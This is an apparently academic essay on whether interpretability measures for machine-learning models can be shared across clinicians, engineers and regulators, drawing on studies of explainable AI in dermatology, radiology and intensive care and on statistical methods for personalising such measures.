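The pneumonia model that Lipton recalls shows why vocabulary is not enough. Rich Caruana and colleagues describe the case in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). In the 1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the patients at high risk and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate. Another program learned readable rules from the same data, and one of them was, in effect:

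if the patient has asthma, the risk of death is lower

Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, and that the lower death rate reflected the intensive care these patients usually received.

Testing the model on new records from the same hospitals would miss this problem. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of pneumonia patients with asthma die when they get intensive care, 15% would die with ordinary care, and 10% of other patients die. A model that predicts 5% for patients with asthma would look accurate in the test, because those patients got intensive care too. If a hospital then relied on the model and gave ordinary care to 1,000 patients with asthma, about 150 would die instead of 50. The model predicts deaths under current treatment, but deciding who needs intensive care requires estimating what would happen without it.

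The problem was easy to see because the rule had a single condition and a surprising conclusion. In a neural network, the effect of asthma is spread over many weights. A doctor could still have tested the network by comparing its predictions for the same patient with and without asthma, but only if they had thought to check asthma. The researchers decided not to use the network because it had probably learned the same pattern and might have learned others that nobody had noticed. Caruana and colleagues later fitted an additive model to the data, with a separate term for asthma that experts could inspect and remove.

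But the rule's simplicity didn't show that it was dangerous. Someone with no medical knowledge could apply it to every patient without a mistake, so a test of simulatability would give that person and a lung specialist the same perfect score, even though only the specialist would object to the rule. A measure for medicine would therefore have to test whether readers notice clinically implausible parts of a model, as well as whether they can predict its outputs.

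This example is fairly good evidence for measuring interpretability by field, because almost any doctor would know that asthma is a danger in pneumonia. Explaining the pattern takes more local knowledge. A doctor from a hospital that didn't send these patients straight to intensive care might see that the rule was odd without knowing where it came from.

Experts can also be wrong to reject a surprising rule. Kovalerchuk and colleagues point out that discoveries often come before the theory that explains them, as Kepler's laws did. A measure that gave higher scores to models consistent with current medical opinion would give lower scores to a model that revealed something new.

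### What clinicians ask for

Tonekaboni and colleagues interviewed six intensive-care and four emergency clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto. The intensive-care clinicians imagined an alarm warning that a patient they had not suspected to be at risk was about to have a cardiac arrest. The emergency clinicians imagined that a model had ranked a patient who seemed well as high-risk.

Clinicians in both departments wanted to know which patient features had led to the prediction, so they could compare it with their own judgement and justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. They also asked how certain the prediction was and what information the model lacked, such as part of the patient's history. They were willing to accept a less accurate model if it was clear why it was less accurate. Many worried that another source of alerts would add to "alarm fatigue", in which staff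 tire of responding to repeated warnings.

A short formula would meet only some of these requests, because it shows which features matter but not how certain a prediction is or whether someone forgot to record an earlier illness. Tonekaboni and colleagues chose ten clinicians who already knew about machine-learning tools. The interviews recorded what these clinicians thought they would want and did not test whether it would help them.

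The clinicians thought that seeing similar past patients could help with a diagnosis, but it did not appeal to them for intensive or emergency care, where time is short. Muggleton and colleagues define a separate measure, inspection time, which is the average time people from a population spend studying a model before using it. A team that meets weekly to plan cancer treatment could spend ten minutes on a model, while an emergency doctor might have less than one. One model could therefore be more interpretable than another for the cancer team but less interpretable for the emergency doctor, even if all the doctors had the same knowledge.

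As with the loan system, people in different roles have different needs. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) cites a distinction between developers, experts in the field and lay people such as patients. A developer may want to know whether a model relies on the rulers and surgical marks that appear in some photographs of skin cancer. A dermatologist wants to know which features of the skin support the diagnosis, and a patient may not know the names of those features. So "medicine" is too broad a domain for measuring interpretability if it includes everyone a medical model affects.

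Developers have often chosen explanations that don't use the field's own concepts. According to *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools*, 17 of 26 papers on explainable AI for skin cancer used images, typically with important areas highlighted, and only eight used text based on concepts familiar to dermatologists. A highlighted area shows which part of the image influenced the model's output, but the dermatologist still has to guess what about that part mattered.

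Another way to help clinicians is to add medical knowledge that the model lacks. *Informing clinical assessment by contextualizing post-hoc explanations of risk prediction models* (2023) does this for type-2 diabetes, using authoritative medical sources. Such information could help a doctor notice something like the asthma rule. But the model did not use this information to make its prediction, so the display has to keep it separate from the explanation of the model. Otherwise, doctors could think the model had used it.

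### Dermatologists with and without explanations

The most recent of these experiments, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), tested explanations in dermatologists' own terms. 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 magnified images, half of them melanomas and half harmless moles. They first saw the images with only the AI's diagnosis, and later with the diagnosis and an explanation that named a visible feature and marked its location. The 2024 study had used a similar system with 116 clinicians and included an initial round without AI.

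| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with AI alone | 72.3% | 79.9% |
| Accuracy with AI and explanations | 73.2% | 82.7% |
| p-value of the difference | 0.34 | 0.013 |
| Clinicians who did better | 52 | 34 |
| Clinicians who did worse | 34 | 20 |
| Clinicians who did the same | 30 | 22 |

The gain in 2025 was 2.8 percentage points, or less than half an image per dermatologist. All the dermatologists saw the explanations in the second round, so part of the gain could have come from looking at the images twice. Chanda and colleagues think this is unlikely, because doctors tend not to remember medical images well. The 2025 system showed only the explanation it was most confident in, which may be why it helped more than the 2024 version.

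Chance could explain why some clinicians in both studies did worse with explanations, so they did not necessarily need a different kind of explanation. If every dermatologist had an 80% chance of diagnosing any image correctly in either round, their changes in accuracy would have a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. The effect size reported for 2025 implies a standard deviation of about 10 points (author's own arithmetic), so the changes are not evidence that explanations harmed anyone.

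Clinicians' experience predicted little about how much they gained from explanations. In 2024, those more involved in examining magnified skin images gained slightly more (a correlation of 0.2), but in 2025 the gain was unrelated to years of experience (−0.08).

The 2024 study has more direct evidence about shared vocabulary. In the first round, clinicians explained their own diagnoses by choosing from a fixed list of features, such as "grey patterns" or "black dots or globules in the periphery of the lesion". Chanda and colleagues compared the choices of every two clinicians who saw the same image:

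overlap = 2 × features both chose ÷ total number of features chosen

If one clinician chose grey patterns and black dots, and another chose grey patterns and white lines, the overlap would be 2 × 1 ÷ 4 = 0.5. The average over 5,165 pairs was only 0.28, compared with 0.27 between clinicians and the AI.

Clinicians who shared a vocabulary therefore often gave different reasons for the same image. Some pairs of clinicians disagreed about the diagnosis itself, and their overlap would have been zero or close to it because the list has separate features for melanomas and moles. Clinicians who gave different reasons may still have understood one another, since a dermatologist who chose black dots could easily follow a colleague who pointed to grey patterns. But an explanation that matches one expert's reasoning will often not match another's, and clinicians in this study trusted the AI slightly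 more when its reasons overlapped with their own.

However, trust is a poor guide to whether the explanations helped. In 2024, the explanations raised clinicians' trust in the AI by about 18% and their confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12%, but did not significantly improve accuracy. Clinicians also agreed with the AI's wrong diagnoses more often (68% of the time, up from 63%), although this increase could be due to chance.

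The accuracy figures in both studies give equal weight to a missed melanoma, which can kill, and a false alarm, which may lead to an unnecessary operation. Two explanations could produce the same accuracy even if one led to more missed cancers, so a clinical measure would need to weight the two errors differently. These weights would need to vary across medicine, because the harm from each error depends on the disease and the treatment.

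### Specialists and other doctors

If specialists and other doctors needed different explanations, a single measure of interpretability would be too coarse for all of medicine. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) tested 106 radiologists and 117 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who have less training in reading X-rays. Each doctor reviewed eight chest X-rays, each with a written diagnosis supposedly from either an AI or a human radiologist. In half of the cases, arrows on the image showed where the problem was.

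The arrows improved accuracy by 5.66 percentage points among the non-radiologists (p = 0.042) and by 3.41 points among the radiologists (p = 0.120). These p-values don't show that the groups differ, and Gaube and colleagues report no statistical model with an interaction between specialty and arrows. The difference between the two gains is 2.25 points, with a standard error of about 3.5 (author's own rough calculation from the p-values), so chance could easily explain it. The radiologists also had less room to improve. Even if the difference is real, it is not a rank reversal, because the arrows helped both groups on average.

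The experiment provides little evidence about understanding. The advice was always correct, so a doctor who agreed with everything would have got every case right. The arrows may have helped doctors check the advice, or they may just have made it more persuasive. A senior radiologist drew the arrows, so they were ideal explanations, not the output of a real system.

In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, ten lung cancer specialists and ten other doctors predicted whether lung cancer patients' disease would be brought under control, first without help and then with a model and a breakdown of how each feature affected its prediction. Sensitivity, the share of patients whose disease was brought under control that the doctors correctly identified, rose from 68% to 83% among the specialists and from 77% to 90% among the others. The similar gains are mildly encouraging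 for a common measure of interpretability. But the doctors received the model and its explanation together, so the study can't show how much either group gained from the explanation.

### Doctors in the same specialty

A narrower group, such as doctors in a single specialty, would have far fewer differences in training, but its members may still disagree. Intensive care doctors often disagree about treatment even before they see a model's suggestion. According to *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, doctors in a simulated ward prescribed widely different doses when given the same information about the same patient. After seeing an AI's suggestion, they changed their prescription in 46% of trials.

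In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) tested explanations in a similar setting. On a computer, 86 intensive-care doctors chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure for 16 patients with sepsis. For some patients they got no advice, and for others they saw what other doctors had prescribed, the dose an AI suggested, or that dose with a list of the features that had mattered most to the AI.

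The AI's suggestion shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml per hour without an explanation and 85 ml per hour with one, so the explanation did not make the advice more influential. Doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not predict how closely they followed the explained advice.

Influence is a questionable measure of success, though. Several doctors commented that the listed features did not seem physiologically plausible. If a doctor rejects bad advice because its explanation is implausible, the explanation has worked, but the experiment would record only that it had little influence. Nagendran and colleagues couldn't score the doses as right or wrong, because no one knows the best treatment for these patients.

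This also limits how far domain knowledge can act as a common standard. Doctors agreed that asthma is dangerous, so they could all use that fact to check the pneumonia model. But they don't agree on the right dose of fluid in sepsis, so two intensive-care doctors may reasonably disagree about whether part of a model is a mistake.

The advice also changed how much the doctors' prescriptions varied, increasing the variation when the recommended dose was higher than doctors would usually prescribe and reducing it when the dose was lower. Researchers therefore cannot measure the variation within a specialty once and apply the result to every model.

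Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, studied how much radiologists differ in what they gain from AI predictions. The predictions came without explanations, so the results are only indirectly relevant to interpretability. The 140 radiologists estimated the probability, from 0 to 100, that a chest X-ray showed each of 15 conditions. Across radiologists, the AI's effect on average error ranged from an increase of about 1.3 points to a decrease of about 1.4. Their average errors without the AI ranged from about 6 to 14 points.

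Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not predict who benefited. If the same were true of explanations, a hospital could not use a doctor's job title to choose the right explanation. But nobody has shown that it is, and explanations may well differ from predictions in this respect.

Yu and colleagues also found no significant relationship between radiologists' skill and their benefit from AI when they measured the two on separate cases. When they used the same cases for both, weaker radiologists seemed to benefit more. That pattern can appear even if AI doesn't help weaker radiologists more, because a radiologist who happens to do badly on some cases without help will probably do better on them the next time, with or without AI. A study that tries to match explanations to clinicians' skill would also need to measure skill and benefit on separate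 cases.

### Formulas for clinical use

Few of these experiments involved models that people can read directly, although researchers have developed such models for medicine. In *Less is More*, Virgolin, Medvet and colleagues (2022) draw on their experience of clinical projects, including some on planning radiotherapy. They argue that formulas with more than 100 components, which several leading programs produce, are too large to interpret, but that size is too simple a measure of interpretability. In their clinical work, defining what users needed took several sessions with them.

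The need for those sessions suggests that medicine has no ready-made measure of interpretability. But they may have been needed because clinical tasks differ, rather than because doctors do. Virgolin and colleagues recommend learning what specific users find interpretable and then testing the results with them, but they report no clinical test of this approach.

In *Interpretable Non-linear Survival Analysis with Evolutionary Symbolic Regression*, a later paper from the same line of research, Rovito and Virgolin (2025) returned to a simple count of the different features in a model. Their program searches for formulas that predict how long patients will survive or remain free of disease, maximising accuracy and minimising the number of features. Each formula is a weighted sum of small expressions with at most seven parts each. The researchers chose to count features partly because a reader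 can consider the effect of one feature at a time, and partly because monitoring fewer features makes a clinical trial cheaper and more reliable.

The count is a common measure rather than one specific to medicine. One of the three-feature formulas includes squares, a fraction and the logarithm of a logarithm. It gets the same score as the sum of a patient's age, weight and tumour stage, which almost any clinician would find easier to read. The count also doesn't measure whether a feature means anything to a doctor or whether its effect is medically plausible, so the asthma rule would get the best possible score of one. Rovito and Virgolin did not interpret the formulas medically or test them with clinicians, and they say only that the formulas "stand a chance of being interpretable".

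### Within medicine and between fields

A measure of interpretability for all clinicians would make sense if clinicians differed less from one another than from people in other fields. None of these studies compared the two, since they tested only medical staff, and most measured diagnoses or prescriptions instead of how well people understood a model. They show that clinicians share some knowledge that outsiders lack but still differ in the reasons they give and the treatments they choose. They don't show whether the shared knowledge or the differences matter more for ranking models.

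To make the comparison, researchers could give clinicians and loan officers the same set of medical and lending models and ask them to predict outputs and look for planted mistakes such as the asthma rule. As with the foresters and probation officers, both groups need to work on both subjects to separate the effect of the reader from that of the topic. Each person would also have to repeat the tasks with new cases to show how much their own ranking changes by chance.

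Suppose the average footrule distance between interpretability rankings of the medical models (0 if identical, about 1 if unrelated) were 0.25 when one clinician ranked them twice, 0.3 between two clinicians, and 0.7 between a clinician and a loan officer. A single measure for medicine would then work well, because knowing which clinician was reading would add almost nothing. If two clinicians were 0.6 apart, a measure for medicine would be only slightly better than one for everyone, and it would be worth testing whether specialty, task or the individual explained the difference.

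## Can a personal measure be carried over to other users or domains?

A measure learned from some people might be a useful first guess for someone new, who could then correct it with a few answers. Virgolin and colleagues propose this for ML-PIE, the system that learns from a user's clicks while it searches for formulas. They write that it could start with an estimator "previously built for other users, or a similar domain (e.g., healthcare)".

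They propose this in a single sentence and do not test it. A brief search found no tests with real users, although one may exist.

Nadizar and colleagues came closest to testing this, using simulated users. Before the first question, they warmed up the estimator on 20 pairs of formulas. In one version, they used the 2020 survey formula to determine which of each pair was more interpretable. In the other, they paired equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures with randomly altered, longer copies and assumed that the originals were easier to read. After five answers, estimators with a warm-up ranked new formulas significantly better than those without one in nine of ten comparisons. The two kinds of warm-up worked about equally well, but estimators without one soon caught up.

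Nobody had rated the physics equations, so even a rough starting point seems to help. But every simulated user disliked every extra component in a formula, and both warm-ups favoured shorter formulas, so the starting point was roughly right for everyone. The simulation therefore couldn't test what happens when earlier users like something that the new user dislikes.

Nadizar and colleagues also reused estimators that simulated users had already trained, running new searches for the same users without asking them for more answers. The results did not differ significantly from those of searches in which the users kept answering. This suggests that someone could reuse their measure in later searches on the same data, which is much easier than passing it on to someone else.

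### What has to stay the same

An estimator could be reused for another user, task, domain or type of model, but only if the new use matches the old one in three respects.

| Change | Input features | Meaning of an answer | Range of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Must describe what matters to both users | Both users must understand the question alike | The new user's models must resemble those the earlier user saw |
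| Task | Must describe what matters for both tasks | A better score on the old task must imply a better score on the new one | Easy to keep the same |
| Domain | Must have the same meaning in both fields | Knowledge of a field must not change what people mean by "interpretable" | Formulas in both fields must have similar sizes and parts |
| Type of model | Must exist for both types | Users must judge both types by the same standard | Changes by definition |

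Suppose an engineer has trained an estimator and a nurse takes over. The estimator also steers the search, so it affects which formulas the nurse sees. If the engineer disliked logarithms, the search may produce few formulas that contain them, and a nurse who doesn't mind logarithms would have little chance to correct the estimator.

When the task changes, the same features may need different weights. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Nofshin, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes explanations by properties such as faithfulness and complexity, then looks for the properties that matter for each task. The same list of properties can therefore be used across tasks with different weights. This is sensible because, in the apartment experiments, the same coefficients helped people with one task and hindered them with another.

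An estimator that uses ML-PIE's original six features is easy to move to another domain, because the features don't depend on what the variables stand for. One trained on house prices can score a formula for pneumonia, but its score won't reflect which medical quantities a doctor knows. An estimator that uses the simple counts from Nadizar and colleagues can't be transferred this way. The counts include one input for each variable, so the housing data need 24 inputs and the heating data need 19. Even if the numbers matched, the count of x₅ would refer to a different quantity in each domain.

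A better set of features would describe the variables in terms that apply to any field, such as whether the reader has used a quantity before or how many measurements go into it. Features specific to one field might capture more of what its readers know, but less of the measure could carry over to another field.

People also apply what they learned in one domain to another, sometimes wrongly. *Transferable XAI* (2026) reports a study in which 16 university students used explanations of an AI's predictions in one domain and then in another. Students without explanations for the second domain overgeneralised from the first. One did mental arithmetic on a new case with the first domain's factors. Students who saw how the factors changed between domains, for example from diabetes to heart disease, could follow the difference. The study was small and qualitative, and it examined people's understanding,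 not a measure. But it suggests that a doctor might find a heart-disease formula easy because it looks like a familiar diabetes formula, and then apply the wrong weights.

A personal measure is probably hardest to carry over to a different type of model. The formula (x₁ + x₂) × (x₃ − x₄) has seven parts on three levels, four of them variables. A decision tree with three questions and four outcomes also has seven parts on three levels. The three numbers that Nadizar and colleagues use to describe shape would be the same for both. To get a prediction, however, a reader carries out all three operations in the formula but answers only two of the questions in the tree. An estimator trained only on formulas could not learn this difference.

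### Does an answer mean the same thing in both groups?

A question has measurement invariance if people with the same level of understanding tend to answer it the same way, whichever group they belong to. Without it, a difference between engineers' and clinicians' answers may come from how they interpret the question rather than how well they understand the model.

Suppose engineers and clinicians rate how well they understand several formulas, from 1 to 7. A separate test measures their actual understanding on a scale from 0 to 1. For each group, a researcher fits this equation:

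rating = a + b × understanding

The table gives an invented result for the engineers and two for the clinicians.

| | a | b | Rating at 0.5 | Rating at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 2 | 5 | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| Clinicians, case A | 1 | 5 | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| Clinicians, case B | 4 | 2 | 5.0 | 5.8 |

In case A, clinicians give ratings one point lower than equally competent engineers. Anyone who compared the averages would wrongly conclude that clinicians understand less. But both groups rate an easy formula two points higher than a hard one, so a measure learned from such gaps could still carry over. In case B, the same difference in understanding changes engineers' ratings by 2 points but clinicians' by only 0.8, so the engineers' weights would be on the wrong scale for clinicians.

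Researchers usually ask several questions and estimate understanding from the pattern of answers. They first check that the questions go together in the same way in both groups. Then they fit one model in which each question has the same b in both groups and another in which b can differ. If requiring the same b makes the fit clearly worse, the questions fail the test. Otherwise, the researchers repeat the comparison for a.

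Clicks only record which of two formulas someone chose, so they have no equivalent of a. They can still fail if engineers take "more interpretable" to mean easier to calculate and clinicians take it to mean more medically plausible. To check for this, a researcher could record both clicks and test results for the same pairs of formulas. Suppose that when one formula lets people predict outputs much better than the other, engineers click on it 85% of the time and clinicians 55% of the time. The clinicians' clicks would then be very weak evidence of what they understand.

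Test questions can have the same fault. A clinician may correctly predict that a model gives an older patient a higher risk without reading the model. To detect this, the researcher can compare engineers and clinicians who got the same score on all the other questions. If 80% of those clinicians and 50% of those engineers answer the question about age correctly, it measures something besides understanding of the model.

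Some evidence suggests that people use rating scales differently. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025) grouped 196 people by how they rated 30 counterfactual explanations. Some people generally gave high ratings, others generally gave low ones, and some judged nearly every explanation highly complex. Understandability ratings were mostly high, but a few people seemed to interpret the word differently, even though the survey defined it as understanding the phrasing.

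The groups also differed in their experience of machine learning (p = 0.030) and their medical background (p = 0.016). But Domnich and colleagues tested six such characteristics, and neither difference would be significant under a strict correction for six tests, which requires a p-value below about 0.008. They also did not test measurement invariance, so if people with medical training do rate explanations differently, we can't tell whether they understand them differently or just use the scales differently.

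### Borrowing from a group

If answers do mean the same thing, a program can combine a new user's answers with what it has learned from a group. Partial pooling does this by taking a weighted average:

estimate = w × user's average + (1 − w) × group average

The weight w depends on how much people differ from one another and how noisy each person's answers are:

w = variance between users ÷ (variance between users + variance within a user ÷ number of answers)

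Suppose each answer gives a rough estimate of how much a nested function, such as the sine of a cosine, lowers a formula's interpretability for that person. The group's average penalty is 0.30, and the new user's answers average 0.70. The variance is 0.01 between users and 0.04 between one user's answers. After four answers, the weight on the user's own average, w, is 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.04 ÷ 4) = 0.5, and the estimate is 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.50. If the user's average is still 0.70 after sixteen answers, w is 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.04 ÷ 16) = 0.8, and the estimate is 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.62.

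Pooling helps most members of the group. With four answers, it reduces the typical error from about 0.10 to 0.07. But the standard deviation between users is 0.1, so if this user's true penalty is 0.70, it is four standard deviations above the group's average. Pooling would then roughly double this user's typical error after four answers, from 0.10 to 0.21.

The error could easily lead to the wrong model. Suppose the program must choose between a short formula with one nested function and a longer formula without any, whose extra length carries a penalty of 0.55. If it estimates the penalty for nesting at 0.50, it picks the nested formula, although this user would find the longer one easier. If the answers keep averaging 0.70, the estimate will pass 0.55 after seven of them.

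Using a group that better matches the new user would avoid the problem. The next table assumes that the group above consists of engineers, the new user is a clinician, and other clinicians have an average penalty of 0.65 with the same variances.

| Answers so far | Pooled with engineers (0.30) | Pooled with clinicians (0.65) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.675 |
| 16 | 0.62 | 0.69 |

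The variance between users matters as much as the average. If the engineers all took the same courses, they will differ less than people in general, and the program will adjust too slowly from their average to a new user's answers. With a variance of 0.04 between users instead of 0.01, the estimate after four answers would already be 0.62.

The program can also check whether the new user fits the group. If the user belonged to the engineers' group, the average of four answers would differ from 0.30 by at least 0.4 in only about 1 in 200 cases. The program could then give the group less weight or look for another one.

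ML-PIE's warm-up borrows more crudely, because the training procedure fixes how quickly clicks move the estimator away from the 2020 formula. Nobody has measured how much users differ to decide how far a click should move it. Nadizar and colleagues warn that too long a warm-up could commit the estimator to the wrong measure of interpretability.

### Clusters, bandits and reward models

Alternatively, the program can sort earlier users into clusters and estimate which one a new user belongs to. Suppose that half of the earlier users have penalties around 0.30 and half around 0.70, with the same variances as before within each cluster. A first answer of 0.70 makes it about 83% likely that the new user is in the 0.70 cluster, and four answers averaging 0.70 make it about 98% likely. The program can then pool the new user's answers with those from that cluster. This works only if the earlier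 users included people like the new user. If they were all engineers, a clinician might not fit any of the clusters.

A bandit can use earlier users' ratings to set its prior, the distribution that describes its uncertainty about an option before a new user has given any ratings. The bandit that chose models of bicycle rentals used the same neutral prior for every user. It could instead have given a negative mean to options that nearly all earlier participants disliked, and kept a large variance for options they disagreed about so that it would still explore those.

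A mistaken prior can do more harm in a bandit than in partial pooling, because it also affects what the user sees. Suppose an option starts with a mean of −0.5. With a variance of 0.5, the program's random draw for it is above zero about 24% of the time, so the user will probably see the option eventually. With a variance of 0.01, the draw is above zero less than once in a million times, so a user who would have liked the option may never see it and correct the prior.

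Work on personalised language models is starting to use similar methods. A reward model scores a language model's possible answers by how much people are likely to prefer them, and a personalised reward model gives different scores for different users. This is only an analogy to measuring interpretability, because these models predict which answers people prefer, and someone can prefer an answer without understanding it.

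Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, use correlations between earlier users' preferences to predict what a new user wants. Suppose 60% of earlier users wanted detailed explanations, and 80% of these also wanted worked examples, compared with 30% of everyone else. Before any questions, there is a 60% chance that a new user wants worked examples (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3). If the user asks for detail, the chance rises to 80%, even though the user hasn't mentioned examples. Bose and colleagues report 80.8% alignment with users' preferences, compared with 68.5% for a method based on reinforcement learning, which also needed at least 2.5 times as many interactions. A user's tolerance for nested functions might similarly predict their tolerance for powers or logarithms, which would reduce the number of questions needed.

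Whether a personal measure carries over also depends on the features it uses. *FaST* (2025), which personalises language models with limited data, describes answers by features such as how precise they are, how abstract they are and how closely they relate to everyday experience. These features could apply to explanations of both inflation and rainbows, so the weights a user gives them might carry over from one subject to another.

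### Language models as stand-ins for users

Researchers might not need many answers from a new user if software could imitate that user. In *ProfileXAI* (Corrales, Ferro Sánchez and colleagues, 2025), a language model rewrites explanations of medical predictions for machine-learning engineers, experts in the field and non-technical users. The explanations come from three methods. SHAP lists how much each input contributed, LIME fits a local surrogate, and Anchor gives a short if-then rule. A language model then rated the rewritten explanations from 1 to 5 on behalf of each kind of user.

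For predictions of heart disease, the simulated non-technical users gave Anchor the highest average rating of the three methods (3.9), and the simulated engineers gave it the lowest (3.5). If real people had given these ratings, they would suggest that Anchor's rank reverses between the two groups. But for thyroid cancer, both groups rated Anchor lowest, at 3.8. The language model may have reproduced a stereotype about what non-technical people like, and we can't tell without real ratings. Corrales and colleagues leave validation with human participants to future work.

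In an earlier paper, *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Domnich, Välja and colleagues (2024) trained language models on real people's ratings of the counterfactual explanations. They picked one person from each of the four largest clusters of raters and, for each person, trained a separate copy of Llama 3 70B to predict whether that person's rating would be low, medium or high.

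| Person | Correct before training | Correct after training |
|---|---|---|
| A | 67% | 87% |
| B | 58% | 66% |
| C | 69% | 90% |
| D | 69% | 90% |

The training clearly helped with three of the four people, but the test was fairly easy. Each person had rated 30 explanations on eight scales, and the researchers kept back 48 of these 240 ratings for testing. The model could therefore be tested on an explanation whose ratings on other scales it had seen in training. If it had learned that someone found an explanation unfeasible and incomplete, it could reasonably guess that they were dissatisfied with it. When the researchers predicted average ratings instead, accuracy was 85% with this kind of test and 81% when the explanations were new. With a smaller model, accuracy fell from 85% to 74%.

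The results also don't show how much of the improvement was personal. A copy trained on average ratings might have predicted these four people nearly as well. To find out, Domnich and colleagues would need to test that copy, and each person's copy, on the other people's ratings. They call their conclusions about individuals tentative. Their method needed 192 training ratings per person, far more than the 50 or so clicks that students gave ML-PIE, so it doesn't yet solve the problem of users who answer few questions.

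Simulated users are easier to justify for choosing what to test on people. Nofshin and colleagues report that their synthetic user studies accurately predicted real users' preferences across three tasks. The simulations also suggested that people with less mental effort to spare engage less with complex explanations, and real users showed the same trend. A researcher with 92 models could use simulation to choose ten for a study with clinicians.

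For a personal measure, a simulation has to reproduce the differences between people as well as their average, because an average can hide cases where two people rank the same models in opposite orders.

### A test with engineers and clinicians

To test the proposal by Virgolin and colleagues properly, researchers would learn a measure from engineers, adapt it to clinicians, and check whether the clinicians understand the models it selects. Both groups should see the variable names and work with the same medical models, so that only the users change, not the domain.

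The researchers would prepare a set of readable models of about equal accuracy for each of four medical outcomes. Perhaps 60 engineers would answer questions about the models' outputs. The researchers would use these answers to estimate how much features such as length, nesting and unfamiliar quantities reduce the share of correct answers, and how much this effect varies between engineers. Each clinician would then answer 16 questions of the same kind, which would also allow a check for measurement invariance. Finally, a program would use four measures to choose models for each clinician.

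| Measure | What it uses |
|---|---|
| Common | The engineers' average, unchanged |
| Fresh start | Only the clinician's own answers |
| Adapted | The clinician's answers, partially pooled with the engineers' |
| Adapted within medicine | The clinician's answers, partially pooled with other clinicians' |

Each clinician would get one model from each measure, with each model predicting a different medical outcome, and the researchers would vary which measure went with which outcome. The clinician would then answer 20 new prediction questions about each model and look for planted mistakes such as the asthma rule. The researchers would score the two tasks separately and would not count the clinician's preferences between models.

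If the adapted measure does better than the fresh start, borrowing from engineers helps. If it also does better than the common measure, the clinician's own answers help too. If pooling with other clinicians improves the results further, the choice of group matters. The adapted measure could also do worse than the fresh start if engineers are a poor guide to clinicians.

Borrowing should matter most when there are few answers, so for half of the clinicians the program would use only the first four of their 16 answers. If people get about 70% of the questions right, around 70 clinicians in each half would be enough to detect a difference of five percentage points between two measures (author's own arithmetic). If each clinician saw a model from only one measure, differences in ability between clinicians would no longer cancel out, and the study would need roughly 130 people per measure in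 each half, or more than 1,000 in total.

The researchers should also report how often two measures lead to the same choice of model. If the adapted and common measures lead to the same choice for nine clinicians in ten, adapting the measure can't make much difference on average, even if it helps the tenth a lot.

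## Do auditors and regulators need one measure for everyone?

Regulators have practical reasons to want a common measure, even if readers differ in what they find interpretable. A hospital can ask each of its clinicians 16 questions and fit a measure to the answers, but a regulator may have to judge hundreds of systems before most of the systems' readers have seen one.

### The case for a common score

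Suppose two companies sell models that predict which patients will need intensive care. Each reports an interpretability score of 0.9, using a measure learned from the choices of its own test user. A hospital can't compare the scores, because the two measures have different scales. It could compare the models if both companies instead reported the number of terms in their formulas.

An auditor can also check the number of terms in a model by recounting them. To check that a model is interpretable to one particular nurse, the auditor has to test that nurse. She may have left, or a year of practice may have made the model easier for her. The company may even have picked her because she found its model easy.

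Minimum requirements are even harder to base on personal measures. A company has to know what its product must achieve before building it, and its competitors should face the same test. A limit of ten terms would give everyone the same clear target. Testing every reader would also be expensive. If 500 employees each answered 40 questions about each of 20 models, they would give 400,000 answers in total.

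A common score can be useful even if it is inaccurate for nearly everyone. Few drivers get exactly the fuel economy on a car's label, but the label still helps them compare cars. Labels in the United States give separate figures for city and highway driving because one car may do better than another in the city but worse on the highway. A single score is enough unless the ranking reverses for some identifiable kind of use.

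However, most of these arguments support a common procedure, which can still take the reader into account. A regulator could require companies to test each model on 50 randomly chosen nurses, with 20 questions each and a pass mark of 75%. Suppose that nurses would get 80% right on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points between nurses. If two laboratories each tested a different 50 nurses, their results would differ by more than five points only about 6% of the time (author's own arithmetic).

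Counting terms is more reproducible than this, but the user studies suggest that simple counts predict people's mistakes poorly. Companies could also game the count. For example, a company could calculate the two-term clinical formula based on age and blood pressure in advance, call the result the "clinical index" and sell a model with one term. To prevent this, a regulator would have to decide which quantities readers already understand, which again depends on the reader's vocabulary.

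### When users rank the models differently

A regulator who tests people still has to combine their results. Suppose three users rank models A, B and C from most to least interpretable.

| User | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Users 1 and 3 rank A above B, users 1 and 2 rank B above C, and users 2 and 3 rank C above A. Majority voting therefore produces a cycle in which every model loses to another by two votes to one. If the regulator compares A with B first and then the winner with C, C wins. A wins if the regulator starts with B and C, and B wins if it starts with C and A. Averaging the positions doesn't help, because every model has an average position of 2.

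The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that other voting rules have similar problems. When there are at least three options, no rule can do all of the following: produce a common ranking from any set of individual rankings, put A above B whenever everyone does, order A and B based only on how people rank those two, and prevent any one person's ranking from deciding every result.

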